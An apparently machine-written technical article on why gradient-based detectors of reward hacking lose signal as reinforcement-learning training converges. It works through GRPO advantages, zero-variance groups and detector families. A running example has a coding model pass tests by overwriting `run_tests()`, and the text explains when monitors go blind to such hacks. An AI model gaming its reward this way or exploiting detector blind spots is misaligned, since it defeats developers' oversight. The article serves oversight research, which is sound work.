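# Why gradient-based oversight signals fade as a reinforcement-learning policy converges

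## Policy gradients, advantages and what a gradient detector reads

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model produces something, a scoring rule grades it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly graded behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after the initial training on text, to improve skills such as mathematics and programming and to shape how a model treats its users. Each adjustment follows a gradient. This is a list with one number per parameter, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the expected grade fastest.

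Reinforcement learning can also teach a model behaviour that nobody wanted, and some researchers look for that behaviour in the gradients. Every answer the model produces during training contributes to the gradient, and the contribution depends on what the model would learn from that answer. A gradient detector compares a single answer's contribution with a reference, or controls which parameters it may change. These contributions may shrink as training goes on, leaving too little signal for a detector to use. We can work out whether they do, and which detectors are affected, with a little algebra.

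### Rollouts, rewards and a test that the model can overwrite

A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The model writes an answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, so an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A rollout is one answer sampled during training, together with its reward.

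Suppose a model is being trained on programming problems. For each problem, it writes code, and the training environment runs that code and then calls a function, `run_tests()`, which checks it against a set of test cases. The rollout earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. But the environment defines `run_tests()` before it runs the model's code, so an answer that contains its own definition of `run_tests()` replaces the real one. If the replacement returns without checking anything, the rollout earns 1 whatever the rest of the code does.

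This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Formal definitions usually separate the proxy reward, which training uses, from the true reward, which the developers care about but usually cannot measure. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) adopts an earlier definition, under which a pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Suppose one version of the coding model honestly solves 40% of its problems and leaves the tests alone, so its expected proxy and true rewards are both 0.4. Another version overwrites `run_tests()` every time and writes working code for only 10% of the problems, so its expected proxy reward is 1.0 and its expected true reward is 0.1, and training on the proxy favors it over the first version.

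Anyone who reads the code can spot this hack, but others are harder to see. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit hacking, where the model's written reasoning mentions the exploit, from implicit hacking, where the reasoning looks plausible and conceals it. In one example, the prompt for a mathematics problem contains the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and the model writes a plausible derivation that ends at that answer. Such cases are the main reason to look beyond the text at quantities inside the model.

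### From expected reward to one gradient per rollout

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward. For a single prompt this is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y),$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$. The reward of a given answer does not depend on the parameters. Only the probabilities do, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

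Nobody can evaluate this sum, since it runs over every answer the model could conceivably write. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting it gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is an average over answers drawn from the policy itself. To estimate it, one samples some answers, multiplies each reward by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, and averages. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, follow the same route to REINFORCE, the classical algorithm of 1992 from which the current methods descend.

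The raw estimate is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, for instance, failures contribute nothing at all, and every success pushes its own probability up, however easy the problem was. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the expected gradient alone, because the term it adds is

$$b(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

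A well-chosen baseline can reduce the variance substantially, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. What remains of the reward after the subtraction is the advantage, $A_i = R_i - b(x)$, and the contribution of rollout $i$ to the update becomes

$$g_i = A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The behaviour of gradient detectors depends largely on the two factors in this product, which is called the advantage-weighted gradient. The first factor, the advantage, is a single number. Its sign determines whether the update moves towards the answer or away from it, and its magnitude scales the update. The second factor, the score gradient, has one entry for each model parameter and points in the direction that would make the answer more likely. It does not contain the reward.

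*DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows the separation by writing supervised fine-tuning and several reinforcement-learning methods as one formula. The methods differ in the source of their data and in a "gradient coefficient" that multiplies the score gradient. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given answers, the coefficient is always 1. If a developer fine-tuned the coding model on one of its own rollouts as a demonstration, the training step would use the score gradient unchanged, apart from a scaling for length. Reinforcement learning multiplies the same vector by an advantage. The score gradient can therefore be computed for any rollout, including one that teaches the model nothing because its advantage is zero.

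### Where the advantage comes from

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard method, computes advantages using a critic, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict the remaining reward from each point in an answer. This prediction serves as the baseline. For a language model, the critic has to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles the memory and computation, according to Shen and colleagues.

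Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without a critic. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and judges each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ then gets the same advantage $A_i$. Methods that compare each answer with its own group in this way are called group-relative.

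Suppose the coding model writes eight answers to one problem. One solves the problem honestly and passes the tests, one passes by overwriting `run_tests()`, and the other six fail. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two passing answers are 0.75 above the mean and the six failures are 0.25 below it, so the variance is $(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$ and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Dividing each deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 for each pass and −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each failure.

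| Rollouts in the group | Reward | Reward minus mean (Dr. GRPO) | Divided by standard deviation (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 honest solution | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 1 answer that overwrites the tests | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 failures | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The honest solution and the hack get exactly the same advantage, so any difference between their updates must come from the score gradients. A gradient detector relies on that difference. Making the model more likely to write a sorting routine presumably requires different parameter changes from making it more likely to redefine a test function.

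The middle column of the table shows Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It still subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues object to that division because a small standard deviation makes a large advantage, which gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the rewards agree. They also remove GRPO's division by answer length because it softens the penalty on long wrong answers.

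How much the first division changes is easiest to see with a lone success. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe that uses mean-only advantages for its search agent, gives the normalised advantage of a success when $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-k)(G-1)}{kG}}.$$

The size of the gap between the rewards of successes and failures does not appear in it. In a group of sixteen, a single success gets +3.75 whether it beat the rest by a full point or by a tenth of a point of partial credit. Without the division, the tenth of a point yields an advantage of about 0.09. (The formula uses the sample standard deviation, with $G-1$ in place of $G$, so for the group of eight above it gives 1.62 instead of 1.73. Implementations differ on this.)

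The argument for baselines requires a baseline that is independent of the sampled answer, but the group mean includes that answer's reward. A baseline that averages only the other rollouts' rewards meets the requirement, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the advantages from the two baselines differ only by the constant factor $G/(G-1)$. For eight rollouts the factor is 8/7, which raises an advantage of 0.75 to 0.86.

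If all eight answers overwrite the tests, every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is 0, with or without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO's formula would otherwise give zero divided by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as in the version in *Shrinking the Variance* (2025). The advantages are also 0 when all eight answers fail. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026), which also trains with groups of eight and rewards of 0 or 1, treats this case as a common failure mode. A group in which all rewards are equal is a zero-variance group. Its rollouts contribute nothing to the policy gradient, although each still has a score gradient.

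PPO and GRPO often take several steps on one batch of rollouts and correct for the policy's drift between steps with a ratio of new to old token probabilities. They also clip this ratio, which removes the gradient from tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the direction given by the sign of the advantage. At the first step on a fresh batch, the ratio is 1 and the gradient is again the advantage times the score. The original GRPO objective also penalises straying from a reference model, which adds a gradient that is not multiplied by the advantage, but many recent training runs omit this penalty.

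### Comparing gradients, and affording it

To say that one rollout's gradient resembles another, or resembles a reference such as the average gradient of known hacks, one needs a measure of similarity between vectors. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Its use here has a justification beyond convenience. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ along a vector $g$, then any other smooth quantity $f$ that depends on the parameters changes by approximately

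$$\eta\, \langle g, \nabla_\theta f \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. Let $f$ measure how likely the model is to overwrite `run_tests()` on a set of held-out problems. The dot product of a rollout's gradient with $\nabla_\theta f$ (the target gradient) then estimates how far a step on that rollout would raise or lower the tendency to hack. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start from this approximation to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. They adjust it for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, whose steps do not follow the plain gradient.

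Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their magnitudes. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. Xia and colleagues prefer it because the gradient of a long answer, averaged over many tokens, tends to have a smaller magnitude than that of a short answer, so ranking by dot product favours short answers merely because of their length.

The dot product scales with the advantage, but the cosine depends only on the advantage's sign. In a two-parameter example with a score gradient of (3, 4) and a target gradient of (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. Multiplying the score gradient by an advantage of 0.01 reduces the dot product to 0.03 but leaves the cosine at 0.6. A negative advantage flips the sign of both. If the advantage is exactly zero, the dot product is zero and the cosine is undefined, because a zero vector has no direction.

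A gradient detector is hard to run in practice because it needs each rollout's gradient separately, whereas ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients over a batch. For a model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each rollout's gradient takes 14 gigabytes, so one group of eight takes 112 gigabytes. Two techniques reduce this memory use.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$, adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only those two. In GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, a typical attention matrix is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries. At rank 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, and together they have fewer than 100,000 entries. A detector can compute gradients for these adapter matrices alone. For Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion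 parameters, Xia and colleagues put the adapter gradient at less than 2% of the model's size.

The adapter gradient can still contain a hundred million numbers per example, so they shrink it with a random projection. They multiply each gradient by a fixed matrix whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, which leaves 8,192 numbers. Each of these is a sum of all the gradient's entries with random signs. When one multiplies the corresponding sums for two gradients, the products of mismatched entries cancel on average and the products of matching entries remain, so the projection approximately preserves the dot product, up to a known scale. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) is the formal basis for expecting the error to be small. The projection cannot restore any difference between two rollouts that lies outside the adapters.

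### Three families of detector

Similarity detectors compare the direction of a rollout's gradient with a reference direction or with clusters of other gradients. The fingerprints of Wang and colleagues are an example, and they use the score gradient without an advantage. Influence scores are the dot product of a rollout's contribution to the update, including its advantage, with a target gradient. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) computes them within single rounds of PPO, while *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows the effect across later rounds. Gradient routing (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) uses a label or similar signal attached to each piece of data to mask its gradient, so that the data can update only a chosen part of the network.

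All three need a gradient from the rollout, but not the same one, and an advantage near zero affects them to different degrees. This matters most late in training because, according to *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), advantages should shrink towards zero as a policy nears its optimum. For the coding model, the optimum of the proxy reward may well be a policy that overwrites `run_tests()` in every answer. The hack would then be most common when each rollout contributes least to the update.

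## How advantages and gradients shrink during training

A rollout contributes its advantage times its score gradient to the update, so the contribution can shrink through either factor. Advantages go to zero when the answers to a prompt all earn the same reward, and score gradients go to zero as the model becomes nearly certain of each token it writes. The two often happen together, but either can happen alone. The arithmetic is simplest for rewards of 0 or 1 under a group-relative method, and most of the published measurements come from that setting.

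### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose the coding model passes the tests on some problem with probability $p$, honestly or not, and writes $G$ independent answers to it. All of them pass with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. What is left is the probability of a mixed group, one with at least one pass and at least one failure:

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

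Every other group is a zero-variance group, with no advantages at all. For groups of eight the formula gives the middle column below.

| Success rate $p$ | Chance of a mixed group (also the mean squared advantage in GRPO) | Mean squared advantage without the division (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.219 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.079 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
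| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.0009 |

The table is symmetric because swapping passes and failures leaves the formula unchanged. A model that passes 1% of the time produces as few mixed groups as one that passes 99% of the time. On a problem that the model cannot solve at first, the signal starts near zero, rises as successes appear, and falls again as failures become rare. Most of the fall comes late. More than half of the groups are still mixed at a 90% success rate, but about six-sevenths of those mixed groups are gone by 99%.

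Larger groups delay the fall in the share of mixed groups. With 64 answers per prompt, 47% of groups are still mixed at $p = 0.99$. But close to $p = 1$, the chance that a group of size $G$ is mixed is roughly $G(1-p)$, so each time the failure rate drops tenfold, groups must be ten times as large to keep that chance the same.

The middle column doubles as a measure of how large the advantages are. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in any mixed group the squared advantages average exactly 1, whatever the split. In a zero-variance group they are all 0. The average over many groups is then simply the share of mixed ones. Without the division, a group with $k$ passes has a mean squared advantage of $\frac{k}{G}(1-\frac{k}{G})$, which is the variance of its rewards, and the average over groups is

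$$p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}.$$

Without the division, this quantity falls somewhat faster, to 4% of its peak at $p = 0.99$, compared with 8% with the division. Near $p = 1$, though, both quantities are proportional to the failure rate, so the division does not prevent the decay.

### Lopsided groups

The average does not show the large difference in advantage between passes and failures. In a group with seven passes and one failure, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. The failure's advantage is as large in magnitude as those of the seven passes combined.

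If passing usually means overwriting `run_tests()`, each hack in this group gets a small positive advantage, and the failing answer gets a large negative one. Averaged over all possible groups, weighted by their probability, the advantage of a passing answer falls from 0.93 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.026 at $p = 0.99$, a factor of about 36. A failing answer at $p = 0.99$ has an average advantage of −2.58. Early in training, when almost nothing passes, the first answer to overwrite the tests is likely to be the only pass in its group, which gives it an advantage of +2.65. A hack's advantage therefore shrinks as the hack becomes habitual.

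For the group as a whole there is an exact expression. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with 0/1 rewards the GRPO update from one mixed group is

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average score gradient of the passing answers and $\bar{s}_-$ that of the failing ones. The lopsided group illustrates why. Seven passes at +0.38, divided by eight, give a coefficient of 0.33 on $\bar{s}_+$, and the lone failure at −2.65, divided by eight, gives −0.33 on $\bar{s}_-$. The coefficient equals the standard deviation of the rewards, the same number that GRPO divided by. An even split gives 0.5. Dr. GRPO's coefficient is $\sigma^2$, which is 0.11 for the lopsided group and 0.25 for the even one.

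Averaged over very large groups, the coefficients become $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with division by the standard deviation and $p(1-p)$ without it. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) obtain the same two weights in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, which compares about two dozen ways of computing advantages. Small groups have lower average coefficients because many of them contain only successes or only failures. At a success rate of 5%, Bay and Yearick calculate that the expected GRPO coefficient for groups of eight is 54% of the value for very large groups, and by symmetry the same holds at 95%. At 99%, their formula gives about a quarter of the large-group value.

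### Different behaviour, equal reward

If five of the eight answers overwrite `run_tests()` and the other three solve the problem honestly, all eight still earn a reward of 1. This is a zero-variance group, so the policy gradient carries no information about the difference between the cheating and honest answers, which is exactly what an overseer would want to see.

If every response in a group receives the same reward, taking several optimisation steps on the same batch still produces no reward gradient from that group. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the GRPO objective for such a group is zero for all parameter values, not only at the starting point.

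Reward can therefore saturate without behaviour saturating. A policy can have a success rate of 1 on every problem and still produce a mixture of honest work and cheating. The reward doesn't favour either, so the mixture can persist indefinitely, apart from the effects of sampling noise and any other terms in the training loss. The score gradients of the five hacks and the three honest answers still differ, and they point in opposite directions where the answers diverge.

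### Nearly certain tokens

To see this, look at the last step of the model's computation. For each possible next token $j$ the network outputs a number $z_j$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: $\pi(j) = e^{z_j} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$. The log-probability of the token $a$ that the model actually wrote is $z_a - \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, and its derivative with respect to each logit is

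$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}[j=a] - \pi(j).$$

As a vector, this is a 1 in the position of the written token and 0 elsewhere (a one-hot vector), minus the model's probabilities.

Suppose the coding model must choose between two tokens, one that starts to redefine `run_tests()` and one that starts work on the problem. In the group above, the model cheats with probability about 5/8. The logit gradient is (0.375, −0.375) for the hacking token and (−0.625, 0.625) for the honest one. When the probability of hacking has risen to 0.99, these gradients are (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.99, 0.99). The hacking token's gradient has become nearly 40 times smaller, while the gradient of the now-rare honest token has grown.

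With a realistic vocabulary the numbers change a little, but the length of the logit gradient stays between $1-\pi(a)$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-\pi(a))$, so it approaches zero as $\pi(a)$, the probability of the written token, approaches 1. The gradient with respect to the parameters is this vector multiplied by the network's Jacobian, the matrix of each logit's derivatives with respect to the parameters. Unless the Jacobian grows enough to compensate, the parameter gradient also shrinks.

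An answer's score gradient is a sum over all its tokens, and the model may be more certain of some tokens than others. A model that always overwrites the tests may still vary its variable names, comments and function order. Those tokens keep contributing to the gradient, while the token that starts the hack contributes almost nothing. The total can stay sizeable even as the part that concerns the hack disappears, which is a problem for detectors that use score gradients to avoid vanishing advantages.

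Reinforcement learning makes a language model's outputs less random. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) considered near-deterministic outputs an unlikely problem for language models except in extreme cases, but reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tracks entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics. The model's entropy as it reads prompts falls during training and eventually levels off, with a larger drop on competition mathematics than on unrelated instructions. Adding a reward for entropy helps maintain it.

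The size of the drop also depends on how the algorithm weights its data. Decugis and colleagues found that giving successes more weight relative to failures made entropy collapse, while giving failures more weight raised it. A developer can therefore strengthen or weaken the tendency of score gradients to shrink. In a zero-variance group, however, advantages are zero by definition, and changing the entropy bonus does not alter that.

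### A bound on the expected gradient

So far the argument has relied on 0/1 rewards. Razin and colleagues prove a theorem that covers any reward between −1 and 1. Write $V(x;\theta)$ for the expected reward on a single prompt $x$. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\, L_{\text{out}}\; \gamma(x;\theta)\; \mathrm{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}.$$

Here $L_{\text{out}}$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\mathrm{STD}[r(x,y)]$ is the standard deviation of the reward over answers drawn from the model. The factor $\gamma(x;\theta)$ is the largest norm of the Jacobian of the logits at any position in any possible answer. If the standard deviation goes to zero while $\gamma$ stays bounded, the expected gradient also goes to zero, whether the answers are all equally good or all equally bad.

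A short argument makes the result plausible. With $V$ subtracted as a baseline, the gradient is the average of $(r - V)$ times the score gradient. A single token's score gradient has length at most $\sqrt{2}\,\gamma$, because the logit part is never longer than $\sqrt{2}$. A whole answer's score gradient therefore has length at most $\sqrt{2}\,L_{\text{out}}\,\gamma$. The average size of $r - V$ is at most the standard deviation of the reward. Multiplying the two gives a bound of $\sqrt{2}\,L_{\text{out}}\,\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}[r]$, which is a little tighter than the theorem's because a standard deviation below 1 is smaller than its two-thirds power. For 0/1 rewards the gradient decays even faster, because it is exactly $p(1-p)(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$, with both averages taken over all possible answers, and $p(1-p)$ is the square of the standard deviation.

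These bounds are little use for predicting the size of an actual gradient. For an answer of a thousand tokens, the theorem's constant is $6000\,\gamma$, and going from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.99$ lowers the last factor only from 0.63 to 0.21. The theorem does establish the limit, but for the average over answers, so a rare failure can still have a large gradient of its own, as in the lopsided group.

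The theorem extends to PPO, which uses a critic. Razin and colleagues bound PPO's expected gradient by the same expression plus a term for how far the policy has moved since it generated the current batch of answers. That term is zero at the start of each iteration. PPO doesn't group answers, so it has no zero-variance groups. With an accurate critic, a pass at $p = 0.99$ has an advantage of 0.01 and a failure has −0.99. The signal fades without reaching exactly zero, and the rare failure again has a much larger advantage in magnitude than a pass.

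Razin and colleagues' experiments in the same work concern the low end of the success range. They used GPT-2 and T5-base, two early language models, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no variation in reward despite a poor average reward, and reinforcement learning did little to improve the model on those prompts. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) derives a similar link between reward variance and gradient size for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the reward. It uses this link to decide which prompts should get more rollouts.

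### What still moves the parameters

Training can still change the policy when the policy gradient is zero. If the loss includes a penalty for straying from a reference model (the KL penalty), its gradient pulls the policy back towards that model, usually the one from before this stage of training, regardless of how the answers scored. An entropy bonus, if there is one, pushes the policy to spread its probabilities more evenly. Weight decay shrinks every trained parameter slightly at each step, which slowly returns the model towards the frozen base model when only a low-rank adapter is being trained.

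*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of the KL penalty. It samples 512 rollouts per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, selects 190 problems that the model solved either every time or never, and trains on those with GRPO. The advantages vanish and the KL term dominates the update. Such problems mainly hold the policy near the reference and do not make it more capable. For a coding model that always cheats, the KL term would pull the policy back towards the reference, an older model that cheated less. A tool that reads the full update would still pick up this gradient, even though it carries no information about whether the latest answer was a successful hack.

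The optimiser adds a complication. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square, and moves the parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If every gradient became a hundred times smaller and stayed that way, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ would both fall a hundredfold. The step would return to its old size, so long as the gradients remained well above $\epsilon$. Small gradients therefore do not imply small changes to the model.

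Adam restores the length of the step but not the quality of its direction. In a batch of 512 prompts with eight answers each, about 508 groups are mixed at a success rate of 50%, and about 40 are at 99%. The rescaled step can be as long as before, but only about 40 groups contribute to it. If each group is about equally noisy, the noise relative to the signal is some 3.6 times larger. Even if the gradient is pure noise and independent from one step to the next, Adam with its usual averaging constant of 0.9 still moves each parameter about 23% as far per step as a perfectly steady gradient would. After a batch with no gradient, Adam's momentum term $m$ retains 90% of its value, so the parameters keep drifting along earlier gradients.

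Razin and colleagues point out that Adam normalises the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with little reward variance still contributes negligibly compared with the other prompts in the batch. They used Adam in all their experiments and still found that small gradients for such prompts were a problem.

Decugis and colleagues describe a case where Adam greatly enlarges a tiny gradient. A token that the model never samples still receives a push on its logit, equal to minus its probability times the sum of the advantages. In GRPO the advantages in a group sum to zero, so these pushes cancel. If an algorithm weights failures more heavily than successes, they do not cancel, and Adam moves the logit of every unsampled token by about the same amount, however improbable the token. Plain gradient descent would leave the logits of very improbable tokens almost unchanged.

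### Zero-variance groups in real runs

The share of zero-variance groups is easy to log, and several teams have published it. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems and found that such groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch. They describe these groups as most frequent at the beginning, when the model often fails every attempt, and near convergence, when it solves many problems every time. This pattern is the inverse of the rise and fall in the table.

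*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower range from a GRPO run on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with groups of eight. Rewards within the group were all equal in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps, or 58.8%. The share was 53.6% early in training, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. It grew less than a simple account of convergence would suggest, and nearly all of the growth came by the middle of the run.

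Differences in difficulty between prompts probably explain why the zero-variance share starts high and rises slowly. If every problem had the same success rate, a zero-variance share of 58.8% would require that rate to be about 94% or about 6%. It is more likely that the model nearly always solves many of the problems and almost never solves many others. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how training can stagnate once the model has mastered the easy problems and cannot produce a single correct answer to the hard ones. According to *Act Only When It Pays* (2025), a prompt that yields no advantages in one pass through the data is more likely to yield none in later passes, and *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that such prompts accumulate during GRPO-based training.

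Bay and Yearick checked the formula against the real distribution of difficulty in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, each with the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, over 64 attempts. They applied the formula to each problem and found that 44% of groups of eight answers would have zero variance, close to the 43% they got by drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts. With 64 answers per group, the formula still gives 17%, and 11% of the problems had either no successes or no failures in the recorded attempts.

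They also simulated training, with 6,000 artificial prompts whose starting success rates came from Big-Math. Each prompt had its own single-parameter policy, so learning on one prompt could not affect another. The zero-variance share rose towards 100% as the policies mastered their prompts. In the published log of a real run of DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards zero-variance groups, the fraction of prompts with only correct answers instead climbs and then levels off well below 100%. Bay and Yearick attribute the plateau to problems that the policy still solves only some of the time.

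Reward hacking may well saturate more completely than mathematics does. Algebra problems differ in difficulty, so a model that gets better at the easy ones still fails many hard ones, but overwriting `run_tests()` works equally well on every programming problem. Once a model has learned to do this, its success rate can approach 1 across the whole training set, including on problems it could not otherwise solve.

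### A run that ended in hacking

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a small example of such a trick taking over in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. An answer is correct if all twelve output digits are right, but the reward depends only on the last two. Each prompt contains a hint in which the last two digits are right and the rest are wrong, so copying the hint earns full reward without doing the task. They first used supervised training on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt.

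Averaged over five runs, the share of test answers that earned the reward rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Among rewarded answers, the share that were hacks rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. Training from a second starting point, with fewer rejected answers in the supervised mixture, gave a similar result, with 98.8% of answers rewarded and 0.5% correct.

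If every prompt had the same success rate, the formula would give a mixed group a 95% chance at the start of the main runs and a 4.7% chance at the end. Both groups in a round would have zero variance in 0.3% of rounds at the start and 91% at the end. Because Moya and colleagues used no KL penalty or weight decay, and skipped the optimiser step whenever a batch had no advantages, a typical late round would leave the model unchanged.

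These values are estimated from the outcome rather than logged. The final figure is uncertain because the success rate comes from test prompts and varied by 0.7 percentage points between runs, which is as large as the remaining failure rate. The formula also assumes that every prompt has the same success rate. Because $P_{\text{mixed}}$ is a concave function of $p$, any variation between prompts makes mixed groups rarer than estimated for a given average success rate.

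Some groups in these runs also contain answers that behave differently but earn the same reward. With a hacked share of 97.8%, and again assuming that share is the same for every prompt, about 16% of the groups in which all eight answers earn the reward would contain both copied and correct answers, and every advantage in those groups would be zero.

It may seem odd that hacks displaced correct answers at all, given that both earned the same reward. The explanation lies in the groups that were still mixed. Let $q$ be the hacked share, and let $\bar{s}_H$, $\bar{s}_G$ and $\bar{s}_N$ be the average score gradients of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues show that under idealised training, with exact gradients and tiny steps, the log-odds of a hack against a correct answer change at the rate

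$$p(1-p)\Big[(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N) + q\,\|\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\|^2\Big].$$

The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with $q$. As hacks become more common among the rewarded answers, they supply more of the gradient, so moving the policy away from rejected answers increasingly moves it towards hacking. The first term can strengthen or weaken this effect, depending on whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones.

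The same $p(1-p)$ as before multiplies the expression in brackets. It falls by a factor of about 36 as the success rate rises from 69.5% to 99.4%. The corresponding weight in GRPO with large groups is the square root of $p(1-p)$, which falls by a factor of about 6. Unless the terms in the brackets grow enough to compensate, most of the shift from correct answers to hacks has to happen while some answers are still failing.

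## Four ways a gradient detector can lose information

The worry about convergence rests on an argument in four steps:

1. A gradient detector reads the gradient of the training objective.
2. As the policy converges, that gradient tends to zero.
3. The detector's reading therefore tends to zero.
4. The overseer therefore loses sight of what the model is doing.

Each step holds for some detectors and fails for others. Detectors can also lose information in ways that the argument leaves out.

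### Which gradient the detector reads

Influence scores fit the argument best. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) score each rollout by the dot product of its PPO loss gradient with a validation gradient, and train only on rollouts with positive scores. The loss has three terms. The policy term is multiplied by the advantage. The value term is the critic's squared error, and the critic's target is its own prediction plus the advantage, so at the start of an update this term's gradient also shrinks with the advantage. When the advantage is zero, only the entropy bonus still contributes a gradient.

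The fingerprints that Wang and colleagues use do not fit this description, because they are score gradients scaled to length one and contain no advantage. Gradient routing does not fit it either. In the version that Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, an outside monitor supplies the label, and the size of the gradient does not affect it.

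### Whether the training gradient tends to zero

As the rewards for a prompt become uniform, its advantages go to zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) states this step as a corollary called "Gradient Signal Decay".

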